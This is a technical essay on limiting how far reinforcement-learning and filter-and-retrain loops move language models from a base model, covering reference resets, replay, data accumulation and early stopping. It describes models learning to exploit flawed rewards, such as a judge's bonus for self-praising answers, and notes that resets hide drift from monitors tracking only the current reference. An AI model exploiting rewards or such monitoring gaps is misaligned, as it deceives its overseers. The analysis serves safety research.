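*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) describes a long reinforcement learning project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, with rewards that a program could compute. The team kept a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001) because it stabilized training and preserved some variety in the outputs. But as training went on, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank.

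Their remedy was a hard reset, in which they copied the current model into the reference and cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine the size of each training step. They reset when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving. The first of eight successive runs ended in instability, and when they extended it, scores on a set of competitive programming problems collapsed. The second run began with a hard reset but otherwise kept the same setup, and validation scores rose again. In later runs they also added data, penalized answers that failed to end properly, drew more samples per prompt and lengthened the context window.

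Liu and colleagues report average gains over the original model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. So much else changed during training that these totals don't show how much the resets contributed. The change from the first run to the second is better evidence, but the reference model was replaced and the optimizer cleared at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially without resets, but that test also removed the KL penalty, so the drop can't be attributed to the resets alone.

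A fixed reference also can't protect anything the model learned after the reference was made. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares a penalty for moving away from the original model with replaying the model's earlier successes. On mathematics problems, the penalty limited the gains, and the model still lost more of what it had learned than it did with replay. On programming problems, which the original model could nearly always solve within 64 attempts, a stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply reduced the improvement.

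### What each reset costs

Suppose that every round trains the model all the way to the penalized optimum, and that this model then becomes the next reference. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", the first two rounds give

p₁(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

p₂(x) ∝ p₁(x) · e^(r(x)/β) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(2r(x)/β)

and T rounds give

p_T(x) ∝ p₀(x) · e^(T·r(x)/β)

This is the optimum of a single round with a penalty of β/T towards the base model. The ratio bound is therefore e^(TR/β), which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The table shows the results for R = 1 and β = 0.5. The harmful output is again the one-in-a-million worst case from the previous section. The last column instead assumes base rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1.

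| Rounds | Equivalent single penalty | Largest possible ratio | Probability of the harmful output | Average reward if evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7 in a million | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | More than 99.999% | 0.975 |

With a fixed reference, the model would stay in the first row for any number of rounds. The last column shows why developers find resets attractive.

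A reset also hides the movement from anyone who monitors only the distance to the current reference. In the evenly spread example, the twentieth round moves the model 0.001 nats from its reference but leaves it 2.7 nats from the base model. A designer who allows resets should keep the base model and measure the distance from it throughout.

Resetting the reference model also makes the effects of a flawed reward harder to undo. With a fixed reference, those effects fade once the designer corrects the reward. After a reset, the reference produces the exploit at an inflated rate. If the corrected reward scores the exploit the same as any other output, the KL penalty holds the model at that rate.

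In a filter-and-retrain loop, the effect of resetting the reference to the current model after every round depends on where the designer put the penalty. If the penalty is in the score, the reset removes it, because the two models are identical and the log ratio is zero for every sample. If it is in the fine-tuning loss, it still restrains each round, but the changes compound across rounds. In the earlier example with a 10% filter and β = 4.17, the largest ratio to the original model approached 10 but never passed it. With resets, the top-ranked outputs gain a factor of about 2.35 each round, so the ratio passes 10 in the third round and reaches about 5,000 in the tenth.

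### The theoretical case for resets

The strongest theoretical support comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*. They study which training methods can find the best responses using resources that depend on how often the base model already gives them. They measure this frequency by coverage, the expected number of samples needed to see one highest-reward response, averaged over prompts, so lower coverage is better.

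They show that REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and many of its relatives, can fail this test badly. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64 of the reward scale, they construct a one-prompt problem on which the base model gives a best response at least one time in six. During training, the probability of a best response becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε, which they call coverage collapse, even though average reward rises throughout.

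A simplified version of the update shows how both can happen. REINFORCE adjusts an output's score in proportion to the output's probability and to how far its reward exceeds the average. The score of a common, decent response can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer, better one, making the better one even less likely. Once the best response has almost no probability, its score barely changes, and training needs exponentially many steps to recover. The construction uses exact gradients, so sampling error isn't the cause.

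A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse if the model must be able to get within ε of the highest reward, because the penalty's strength β can then be at most proportional to ε. In the evenly spread example, the optimum falls short of the maximum by about β, so reaching 0.99 takes a β of about 0.01. A penalty that weak doesn't noticeably pull the model back until the best response has become very rare, and it would also permit a ratio of e¹⁰⁰.

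Resets offer a way around this conflict. Each round can use a strong penalty, which keeps the model near its reference and makes the training problem easier, while successive rounds carry it as far as necessary. If every round reaches its optimum, Huang and colleagues show that the shortfall after T rounds is at most

β · ln C / T

where C is the base model's coverage. For C = 6 and β = 0.5, that is 0.18 after five rounds and 0.045 after twenty. The best responses also become more likely in every round.

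Real training only approximates each optimum, so Huang and colleagues prove a version that tolerates errors. The shortfall is then at most β · ln(2C)/T, and on most prompts every intermediate model gives the best responses at least half as often as the base model. The tolerance is tight. For C = 6 and T = 20, each round must end within about 1.6 millionths of a nat of its target, and "most prompts" means at least three quarters. They also show that simplified versions of several common algorithms can meet such conditions with polynomially many samples and training steps. Those complete guarantees cover single responses to a prompt from models that adjust weights on fixed features, with a reward linear in the same features. Huang and colleagues expect the main insight to apply more broadly but haven't proved it for full language models.

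This case for resets is weaker in a filter-and-retrain loop. Coverage collapse comes from following the gradient of average reward. An exact ranking filter never makes the top-scoring outputs less likely, so it doesn't need resets to protect them. A real loop can still lose a rare good output that doesn't appear in its samples, but changing the reference won't bring that output back.

### When the highest reward is a mistake

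This theory assumes the reward is correct and defines the best response as the one with the highest reward. If the top-scoring output is an exploit, the same theorem guarantees that resetting the reference model will lead the trained model to it. A fixed reference model keeps the trained model from reaching the highest reward, which is a drawback when the reward is correct but protects against exploits when it is wrong.

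Once the reference model is updated, a harmful output's rarity gives little protection. In the table's worst case, the harmful output makes up about half of the model's outputs after β · ln(1/b) rounds, where b is its base probability. At β = 0.5, this is 7 rounds for a one-in-a-million output, and only three or four more for an output a thousand times rarer.

Resets are usually triggered by falling or flat validation scores, which adds to the danger. Liu and colleagues used this trigger with program-checked rewards, and the resets restored progress. But when the reward is a learned proxy, falling validation scores may mean that the model has begun to exploit the proxy. A reset would then make the damaged model the new reference and let it exploit the proxy further. The designer should first return to an earlier checkpoint and find out why the scores fell.

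Resetting the reference model is less risky with a reliable pass/fail check, because under exact training the limit set by the base model's pass rate holds whichever model is the reference.

### Better results than the equivalence predicts

Ackermann and colleagues derive the same equivalence between T rounds with resets and one round at β/T, but found that the two differ in practice, so weakening the penalty may not be a substitute for resetting the reference. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model for training and a larger "gold" reward model to measure true quality, and reset the reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

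| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On the smaller Pythia model, they also compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06, which the equivalence predicts will match after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. No constant penalty strength they tried matched the gold reward from resets. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i came closer but still fell short.

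In their explanation, the gradient grows and the reward climbs quickly at the start of each round. After the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and the model settles in the kind of flat region that gradient regularization also favours. The reward model's errors on the current outputs fell at the same time. The next round's penalty then keeps the model near this region, where the reward is more accurate.

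This would explain why long rounds helped and why a weaker penalty wasn't an adequate substitute. It also means the results may not transfer to a loop that resets after every brief round of fine-tuning. The proof linking flatness to accuracy assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise and a true reward that changes smoothly, but language models produce discrete text. A flat region can also still contain an exploit.

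The advantage was much less consistent on the general instructions in AlpacaFarm. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, resets won 17.4% of comparisons on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 16.9% for the ordinary penalty, but on a 3-billion-parameter model they won 49.2%, compared with 52.8%. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Resets did worse twice (22.3% to 25.1% and 27.1% to 27.6%) and better once (42.4% to 38.5%). The better result came with the most accurate of the three reward models, which fits the theory that moving further towards the highest reward helps when the reward is good.

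These experiments are good evidence that resets can raise average quality even with an imperfect reward. But they don't restore the ratio bound, because a 78% win rate would barely change if a one-in-a-million harm had become 10,000 times more likely.

### References that follow slowly

A possible compromise is to let the reference trail behind the model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two ways of updating the reference during direct preference optimization and related methods. A hard update copies the model into the reference at regular intervals, and a soft update blends the model's weights into the reference at every step. For models trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 15.9% with a fixed reference to 20.2% with hard updates and 21.3% with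 soft updates.

They also measured KL divergence from the original model. At the same divergence, models trained with an updated reference got better quality ratings from GPT-4, and their best ratings were higher. But those best ratings came at a greater divergence from the original. Lowering β alone didn't produce the same results. The gains depended on the update rate and the model. On a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the soft version lost more comparisons than it won in both tasks. Ackermann and colleagues found little or no benefit from the hard version on summarization.

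A soft update can still replace the reference quickly. In the main Pythia tests, the model in training contributed 60% of the new reference at every step, so the original weights' share fell to about 0.01% after ten steps. Zhang and Ba (2026) moved the reference far more gradually in *EMA Policy Gradient*, using an exponential moving average (EMA). At their recommended setting, the reference becomes a mix of 99% old reference and 1% current model every ten steps, so the original weights' share takes about 690 steps to halve.

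Replacing the fixed reference with a moving average raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8% on seven sets of questions, which it answered with the help of a search engine. The penalty calculation mattered even more, since an earlier moving-average method that penalized whole responses rather than individual tokens reached only 10.6%. Zhang and Ba describe the rewards in these tasks as reliable, so the results don't show what a moving-average reference does when the model can exploit the reward.

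In the exact calculation, a slow reference delays the loss of the bound without preventing it. Suppose each round reaches its penalized optimum, and the reference then keeps a share η of its own log-probabilities and takes the rest from the new model. (Actual methods average weights, so this is only an approximation.) The reference moves by (1 − η) · r/β per round, and after T rounds the ratio bound is

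e^((R/β) · (1 + (T − 1)(1 − η)))

With R = 1, β = 0.5 and η = 0.9, the bound is 330 after 20 rounds and about 3 billion after 100. With hard resets, the bound is 2.4 × 10¹⁷ after 20 rounds.

### A rule for resets

For a designer who needs a ratio bound, the simplest choice is to keep the base model as the reference. The designer can instead allow the reference to be reset under one of two conditions.

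The first is to charge every round to the budget. If each round reaches its optimum and the reference moves between rounds, staying within M requires

T ≤ β · ln M / R

With β = 0.5, R = 1 and M = 1,000, this allows three rounds, and so two resets, for a total factor of about 400. At M = 10 it allows one round and no reset. The cap holds even if the reward changes between rounds, provided its range doesn't exceed R. A stronger penalty permits more rounds, but the total movement is the same. For example, 20 rounds at M = 1,000 need β = 2.9 and end at the same model as one round at β = 0.145. Starting each round from the original weights doesn't reduce the count if the reference still moves.

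For a long run, the better option is to keep a second penalty. The designer penalizes distance from the moving reference with strength β and distance from the base model with strength γ. If ℓₜ(x) is the log ratio to the base model after t rounds, each exact round gives

ℓₜ₊₁(x) = (β · ℓₜ(x) + r(x)) / (β + γ) + constant

The log ratio now settles at r(x)/γ plus a constant, so no output's probability can rise by more than a factor of e^(R/γ), however many resets there are. When R = 1, setting γ to 0.145 limits the increase to just under 1,000-fold. If β is 0.5, the limit is about 140-fold after five rounds and 950-fold after twenty. The influence of an old, flawed reward also fades again, by about 22% per round.

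With the second penalty, the loop is no longer expected to reach the highest reward, because it ends at the same optimum as a fixed anchor of strength γ. It might still preserve the easier training and flatter path that Ackermann and colleagues observed. Their gains came from resets without a second anchor, so a designer would have to test whether they persist with one. If they don't, the extra performance came at least partly from moving farther from the fixed anchor than the budget allows.

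## Mixing original-model or human data into each round

Replay means adding fresh base-model samples or human-written examples to the filtered outputs in every round. It can keep the model close to the base model through the training data alone, much as a second penalty does when the main reference moves. If replayed data make up a large enough share of the training set, no output can become more than a fixed number of times likelier than it was under the base model, however many rounds the loop runs. But the share needed is high, and the resulting model often improves very little.

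### The share that gives a bound

Let α be the replay share and k the selection factor. Under exact training on a mixture of base-model samples and filtered outputs, the next model is

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p₀(x) + (1 − α) · fₜ(x)

where fₜ is the distribution of the outputs that the filter kept. The filter can multiply an output's probability by at most k, so fₜ(x) is at most k · pₜ(x). If M(t) is the largest ratio to the base model after t rounds, then

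M(t+1) ≤ α + (1 − α) · k · M(t), with M(0) = 1

Everything depends on the growth factor (1 − α)k. If it is below 1, the ratio never passes

α / (1 − (1 − α)k)

At this value, the right-hand side of the recursion equals M(t). If the ratio is below this value in one round, it stays below it in the next. The ratio starts at 1, which is never above this value.

A convenient choice is α = k/(k + 1). The numerator is then k/(k + 1), the denominator is 1/(k + 1), and the limit is exactly k, so an endless loop has the same bound as one round without replay. For best-of-4 this takes 80% replay, and for a top-10% filter about 91%. For any other limit M, the required share is

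α = M(k − 1) / (Mk − 1)

The calculation uses neither the reward's range nor the number of rounds, and it still holds if the designer changes the reward along the way. But the bound disappears abruptly when the share falls to 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for a top-10% filter:

| Replay share (top-10% filter) | Largest ratio after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 91% | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 90% | 46 | None |
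| 89% | 1,150 | None |

A difference of two percentage points in the replay share separates a mild loop from one that has used up a budget of 1,000. This share has to be measured by training weight, so a trainer who goes through the filtered outputs twice and the replayed ones once turns a nominal 91% into 83%. The share also has to hold on every prompt. If a company mixes general conversation into a loop that filters answers to medical questions, the replay share on the medical questions is zero.

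Above the threshold, replay also reduces the damage from bad luck. In the first section's unlucky run, the filter kept one chance copy of a one-in-a-million output. If the designer adds 10,000 base samples to the 1,000 kept outputs, the copy is one of 11,000 training examples, about 91 times its base rate. That is still above the limit of 10 times, which applies only to the average over runs. But the excess over the limit shrinks by at least 9% per round on average, whereas without replay the output would become ten times more likely each round.

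Replay also reduces the effects of old mistakes. Suppose a flawed reward has made an exploit too common, and the designer corrects the reward so that the filter keeps the exploit at the same rate as other outputs. Each later round multiplies the exploit's excess over its base rate by 1 − α. With 80% replay (α = 0.8), 4% of the excess remains after two rounds.

### What the bound costs

To see the price, rank each output by its base percentile, the percentage of base-model outputs that score below it. The base model averages 50, and a single top-10% selection averages 95. In a loop with 91% replay, ten elevenths of the training data average 50 and the rest cannot average more than 100, so the model averages at most

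(10/11) · 50 + (1/11) · 100 = 54.5

The loop gets very close to this ceiling, so unlimited rounds gain about 4.5 points, while one plain selection with the same ratio bound gains 45. For best-of-4 with 80% replay, the average settles at 57.5, compared with 80 for a single best-of-4 selection.

A gentler filter wastes much less. The table compares three filters, each with enough replay to hold the ratio to 10:

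| Kept share | Replay share needed | Final average percentile | Rounds until the ratio passes 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 54.5 | 8 |
| 50% | 52.6% | 72.5 | 13 |
| 90% | 11.0% | 90.5 | 63 |

These averages match those for a KL anchor in the training loss at the same ratio, because both controls settle on the same model. The outputs that the filter keeps become 10 times likelier than under the base model, and all others fall to α times their base probability. That is a drop of only 9% for the 10% filter, but the 90% filter leaves them at about a ninth of their base probability. The choice between the two controls can therefore depend on convenience. Replay needs only samples, while the anchor needs the base model's probabilities at every training step.

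None of the three filters beats the 95 from a single quantilizer step, as Taylor's optimality result implies. A designer with a fixed reward and enough samples should take that step and stop. Replay makes more sense when the loop has to keep running, for example because people are still finding and fixing flaws in the reward. Replay also guarantees that every output keeps at least a fraction α of its original probability, so later rounds can still find good outputs that an earlier reward undervalued.

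### The threshold in published proofs

Ferbach and colleagues had already proved a version of this bound for their model of users who pick among K images. They mix one part of reference data with λ parts of selected data, so α = 1/(1 + λ). If λ is below 1/(K − 1), they show that

KL(pₜ ‖ p₀) ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

in every round, when the loop starts from the reference distribution. The condition on λ is the same as α > 1 − 1/K.

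Their proof establishes a stronger result than the theorem states. It shows by induction that no output's ratio exceeds 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), and takes the logarithm only in the last line. Writing λ in terms of α turns this bound into the recursion's limit with k = K. For best-of-4 with 80% replay, λ is 0.25, so the ratio is at most 4 and the KL bound is 1.39 nats. The KL bound alone would allow a one-in-a-million output to rise to about 13% of all outputs, while the ratio bound limits it to four in a million.

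They also prove that the model stays better than the reference data, as measured by the reward. In the long run, the guaranteed gain in average selection weight is α(1 − α) times the minimum gain they prove for one round without replay. At 80% replay, it is 16% of that minimum. The true gain can be larger, but the factor shows the same trade-off as the percentiles.

Zhao and colleagues reached the same threshold when they studied whether the loop settles down. When α exceeds 1 − 1/K, each round multiplies the total variation distance between any two starting models by at most K(1 − α), which is less than 1. This distance is the largest difference in the probability that two models give to any set of outputs. Because it shrinks every round, the loop approaches the same end state from any starting point. For best-of-4 with 80% replay, the distance to the end state falls by at least a fifth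 per round, so at most 11% of it remains after ten rounds.

The same condition protects against errors in the reward. Without replay, a tiny error can move all the probability from one top-scoring output to another. With it, if no score is off by more than η, the whole course of training stays within a distance of

η · K(1 − α) / (4 · (1 − K(1 − α)))

of the error-free course. At 80% replay and η = 0.1, which changes each selection weight by about 10%, the distance is at most 0.1. That is reassuring about typical behaviour. It means little for a one-in-a-million harm, which could become 100,000 times likelier without moving the model by more than 0.1, so the ratio bound is still necessary.

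A loop can also converge and still change the model a lot. Zhao and colleagues show that for unlimited K, any positive replay share leads to a single end state if the highest reward level has positive probability under the reference data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, selection weights are e^r, and replay is 50%. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model and reward 1, while everything else has reward 0, its probability at first grows by a factor of about ½ · e = 1.36 per round. It levels off at a stable 21% of all outputs, which is 209,000 times its probability under the base model.

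The replay share needed to keep that output rare follows from the recursion. With unlimited K, the selection factor is at most e^R, where R is the range of the reward. For R = 1 this bound is 2.72, so the replay share has to exceed 63%. For finite K, Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges below their threshold.

### Too little replay

Below the threshold, the ratio grows exponentially until the harmful outputs become too common for the filter to favour them any further. Suppose half the training data come from the base model and the other half from a top-10% filter. The growth factor is ½ · 10 = 5. If the highest-scoring outputs are a harmful set with a base probability of one in a million, the recursion gives:

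| Round | Harmful share without replay | Harmful share with 50% replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 in a million | 5.5 in a million |
| 3 | 1,000 in a million | 140.5 in a million |
| 6 | 100% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 44% |
| 9 | 100% | 50% |

By round nine, the filter keeps only harmful outputs, and only the replayed half of the data still resembles the base model's output. Replay has delayed the spread of harmful outputs by about three rounds and halved their final share of the data.

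A round cap restores a bound. After three rounds the largest ratio is 140.5, compared with 1,000 without replay, and a budget of M = 1,000 allows a fourth round, which brings the ratio to 703. In general, with c = (1 − α)k, the ratio after T rounds is at most

cᵀ + α · (cᵀ − 1)/(c − 1)

However, the mixed loop reaches lower reward even with the extra round. Half of its training data averages the 50th percentile, so its outputs cannot average above the 75th. Three top-10% rounds without replay average the 99.95th percentile.

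Ferbach and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence as the reward, this time mixing two parts real photographs with one part selected images. The ten classes stayed at roughly equal proportions, and the average reward rose before levelling off. They kept 2,500 of every 50,000 images, which suggests K was about 20. In that case their theorem would require over 95% real data, but the run used 67%. Moderate replay can therefore preserve variety with much less real data than the theorem requires, at least when the reward favours some classes only indirectly.

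Wei and colleagues tested a much stronger preference on the same images. Users first favoured airplanes, and their tastes drifted slowly towards what the model showed them. After 20 rounds with no real data, over 95% of the images were airplanes. With half real data, the proportion settled at around 50%. A model that matched its training data exactly could reach at most 55%, because only a tenth of the real images are airplanes. At 90% real data, all the classes stayed close to equal, and a run in which users first favoured cats ended with similar proportions.

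Most of these settings were single runs, and airplanes were common to begin with, so no ratio could exceed 10. The experiments also fall far outside the conditions of the theorem that motivated them. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the users' tastes reach a single joint end state if the selected share is small enough, which by their formula means about one in 10 billion at the selection strength they used. The proof uses worst-case constants, and the stable runs at 10% show how pessimistic those are, but the runs don't guarantee anything about rare outputs.

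Their text experiments cast doubt on the assumption of exact training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on news in four categories. Even when all the training data were real and evenly balanced, the model did not produce the categories equally often. When 90% of the data were real and balanced, exact training would have made at least 22.5% of the output world news, but the model produced only 12%. Since training can fall short of a predicted minimum by nearly half, a designer can't assume that it will keep much rarer outputs below a predicted maximum.

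### Base samples or human data

Base-model samples are the simplest data to replay, because the designer can generate as many as needed for every prompt. The resulting bound also refers to the distribution in which the company measured its rate of harm, but only if the samples are unfiltered and drawn with the same settings as in that measurement.

Replay requires only modest extra sampling when the filter is strict. To keep 5,000 outputs with a top-10% filter, the designer already samples 50,000, and a replay share of 91% requires another 50,000 from the base model. The larger increase in compute is in training, because the dataset grows from 5,000 examples to 55,000.

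Human data change what the bound means. If h is the distribution of human outputs and c = (1 − α)k is below 1, the same recursion gives

pₜ(x) ≤ cᵗ · p₀(x) + (α/(1 − c)) · h(x)

For best-of-4 with 80% human data, this is 0.8ᵗ · p₀(x) + 4 · h(x). After 20 rounds, the base model's term is about 1% of its original size. An output that people never produce would become steadily rarer, even if the base model produced it fairly often. That would answer part of Cohen and colleagues' objection to KL penalties, which is that the base model only imitates people.

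In practice the designer never has h itself. Most prompts have one human answer or none, and a model that fitted the data exactly would repeat a prompt's single answer 80% of the time. Real models generalize from the examples, and their predictions in unfamiliar situations have the weakness that Cohen and colleagues describe. Cost is another obstacle, since 5,000 filtered outputs at 80% replay require 20,000 human ones. If people's answers are worse than the base model's, training may also leave the model worse than it started.

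Human data may also contain the loop's own output. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, already includes synthetic ones. Suppose 80% of the training data in a best-of-4 loop is labeled human, but one in 16 of those examples is a filtered output from the latest model. The true replay share is then 75%, exactly the threshold at which the bound no longer holds. A designer who relies on human data should therefore use a fixed collection from before the loop began, or one whose origin is certain.

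The designer can replay data in different proportions from ordinary output. Under exact training, every kind of content keeps at least α times its share of the replayed data, so replaying more of one kind helps protect it. Wei and colleagues treated this as an optimization problem. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at 8% or more of the images while users favoured airplanes, and they assigned higher collection costs to the four protected classes.

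Their solution used 33% real data, almost all of it from the four protected classes at 24.3% each, and kept all four above 8%. With 50% real data in equal proportions, all four fell short of that, at 5.9% to 7.7%. Equal proportions worked at 80% real data, but scored about 50% higher than the designed mixture on their cost measure. The method sets minimum shares only for content that someone has named. The recursion's ceiling is now relative to the designed mixture, and with 33% replay a strict filter has no ceiling.

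Recent advice on replay comes mostly from people worried about losing variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends capping the synthetic share at a safe level, which depends on the task, and keeping a permanent core of human data in every round. It also advises against cutting off unlikely outputs during sampling, so that rare content stays in the training data. For a designer worried about rare harms, the drawback is that this preserves unusual bad answers as well as good ones.

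### Keeping the data from every round

A loop can also keep everything it has ever trained on. Suppose the dataset starts with a batch of base-model samples, each round adds a batch of filtered outputs of the same size, and the designer trains on the whole collection. After t rounds the collection has t + 1 batches. The next model averages over those and one new one, so the largest ratio obeys

M(t+1) ≤ M(t) · (t + 1 + k)/(t + 2)

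Multiplying the factors for T rounds gives

M(T) ≤ (k + 1)(k + 2) ⋯ (k + T) / (T + 1)!

For best-of-4 and ten rounds, this is (14 · 13 · 12)/24 = 91. Training only on each round's winners gives 4¹⁰, or about a million.

| Selection factor | Ten rounds, newest data only | Ten rounds, all data kept | Growth with all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 6 | Linear |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | 91 | Roughly as T³ |
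| 10 | 10 billion | 16,796 | Roughly as T⁹ |

The ratio's growth slows from exponential to polynomial but never stops, because the base model's share of the data keeps falling, to one eleventh after ten rounds. With a selection factor of 2, the ratio after T rounds is (T + 2)/2, so it would take almost 2,000 rounds to reach a budget of 1,000. With a top-10% filter, it would reach that budget in six rounds.

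Mixing in original data became popular as a remedy for a different problem, model collapse, in which small sampling and fitting errors add up as each model trains on its predecessors' unfiltered output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, starting a new model from scratch in each generation. The loss on held-out stories rose steadily when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated alongside the original stories.

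The benefit did not come only from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also replaced the stories each time with a larger synthetic set, matching the size of the accumulated one, and performance still got worse, though more slowly. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. The model's error still rose slowly, and its later faces lost details such as glasses.

In linear regression, accumulating data provably keeps the error below a fixed limit for any number of generations. According to *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), the limit on excess error is π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first model's. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) shows that accumulation also prevents collapse in a broad class of models, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. The number of samples needs to grow only slowly with the number of rounds.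 The paper also gives examples in which its assumptions fail and models collapse arbitrarily quickly despite accumulating data.

None of these results involves a reward. With no selection, k is 1 and the recursion gives a ratio of 1 in every round, so accumulating data repairs the error from inexact training, which the recursion leaves out. Consistent with this, Ferbach and colleagues show that with unlimited samples, no filter and fixed proportions for the earlier rounds, the model stops changing. A filter adds a systematic push in one direction, and old data only dilute it.

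*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gives a less favorable result for mixtures. It proves, for a simplified kind of model, that synthetic data generally keep hurting predictions of real data unless their share goes to zero, and that the harm can be greater for larger models. Synthetic data here means any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data, including filtered outputs. But a designer who filters wants the model to differ from ordinary data, so the higher prediction error on ordinary data is partly intended. The result gives reason to expect some loss of general ability at any fixed replay share, and it doesn't contradict the ratio bound.

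Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, is an early large-scale example of reusing samples from earlier rounds in a reward-filtered loop. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe training successive chat models on the best-scoring samples. At first, each round used only samples from the previous model, and some abilities got worse, such as writing rhyming lines. Later rounds also included top samples from all earlier versions. The paper reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

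The bound depends heavily on how a loop reuses old samples. The figure of 91 assumes that each round's winners stay in the dataset as a separate batch. If the designer instead pools the candidates from all rounds and keeps only the best answer to each prompt, a rare top-scoring output is kept if it appears anywhere in the pool. The largest ratio then grows by a factor of K + 1 per round after the first. For best-of-4, it reaches 4 · 5⁹, or about 7.8 million, after ten rounds, which is worse than discarding the old samples altogether. Replaying a model's earlier successes, as *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* does, likewise preserves what the filter selected and does not pull the model back toward the base model.

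### When the selectors disagree or attack

The ratio bound holds for any reward, including one that an attacker controls. With 80% replay in a best-of-4 loop, malicious raters can't make any output more than four times as likely as it was under the base model. The loop may still fail to serve its genuine users.

Wei and Zhang examine that second question. They imagine a company that pays people to pick the wrong outputs on a competitor's platform, so that the competitor's next model learns the wrong preferences. Their lower bound on the genuine users' average reward is its value on real data plus a term with the same sign as the smallest covariance between the two groups' selection weights. If the attackers' preferences oppose the users', this term is negative, and real data no longer guarantee that the model will be at least as good as the data.

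Wei and Zhang tested mixing in real data on CIFAR-10, with users who preferred some classes to others and an attack that altered 20% of the preference labels. Without real data, the attacked model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Mixing in real photographs moved the class proportions back towards those of the dataset, but not towards what users wanted. They conclude that a limited amount of real data fails to defend against the attack.

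That is right if the aim is to learn the users' preferences, because real photographs contain no information about which classes people prefer. Adding them can dilute a bad signal but can't supply a good one. The same experiment is more encouraging if the aim is to limit harm, since dilution keeps the ratio down.

Using several rewards is another way to preserve variety that needs no real data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop that chooses at random between two rewards for each selection. If each reward has its own well-separated group of top outputs, the model ends up putting all its probability on those two groups, split roughly in proportion to how often the loop uses each reward.

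Using more than one reward prevents one preference from taking over, but it doesn't limit how many times likelier an output can become than under the base model. If the top outputs under one reward are exploits and the loop uses that reward half the time, exploits end up as about half of what the model produces, however rare they were at the start. Enough replay in the same loop would cap their increase at a fixed multiple of their base-model probability.

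## Stopping early on held-out measures

Round caps, anchors and replay limit how far a model moves whether or not it is improving, while early stopping depends on measured quality. After each round, the designer evaluates the model with a measure that plays no part in filtering or training, ends the loop when the results stop improving, and releases the best model so far. This directly produces the effect that Gao and colleagues attributed to the KL penalty. Early stopping protects against overoptimization that lowers average quality, but a rare harm can grow a thousandfold before any evaluation of practical size detects it.

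### The procedure

1. Choose a held-out measure that doesn't share the proxy reward's errors.
2. Before the first round, fix the number of outputs to evaluate, the size of decline that counts, the number of declines that ends the loop and the maximum number of rounds.
3. Evaluate the base model and every later model in the same way, and save each one as a checkpoint.
4. When the rule says stop, release the checkpoint with the best held-out result, even if that is the base model.

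Choosing a held-out measure is hard because some measures miss the damage that training does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to follow instructions, with another language model as the judge. They gave the judge a known flaw, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The model trained with that bonus scored 23.7 on a separate instruction-following test, down from 31.7 before training, while a model trained without the flaw scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language model to compare answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5, the untrained one 10.3 and the one trained without the flaw 8.5. Choosing among the three by Arena-Hard score would have selected the worst at following instructions. Wang and colleagues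 suspect that the benchmark's evaluator rewards some of the same tricks.

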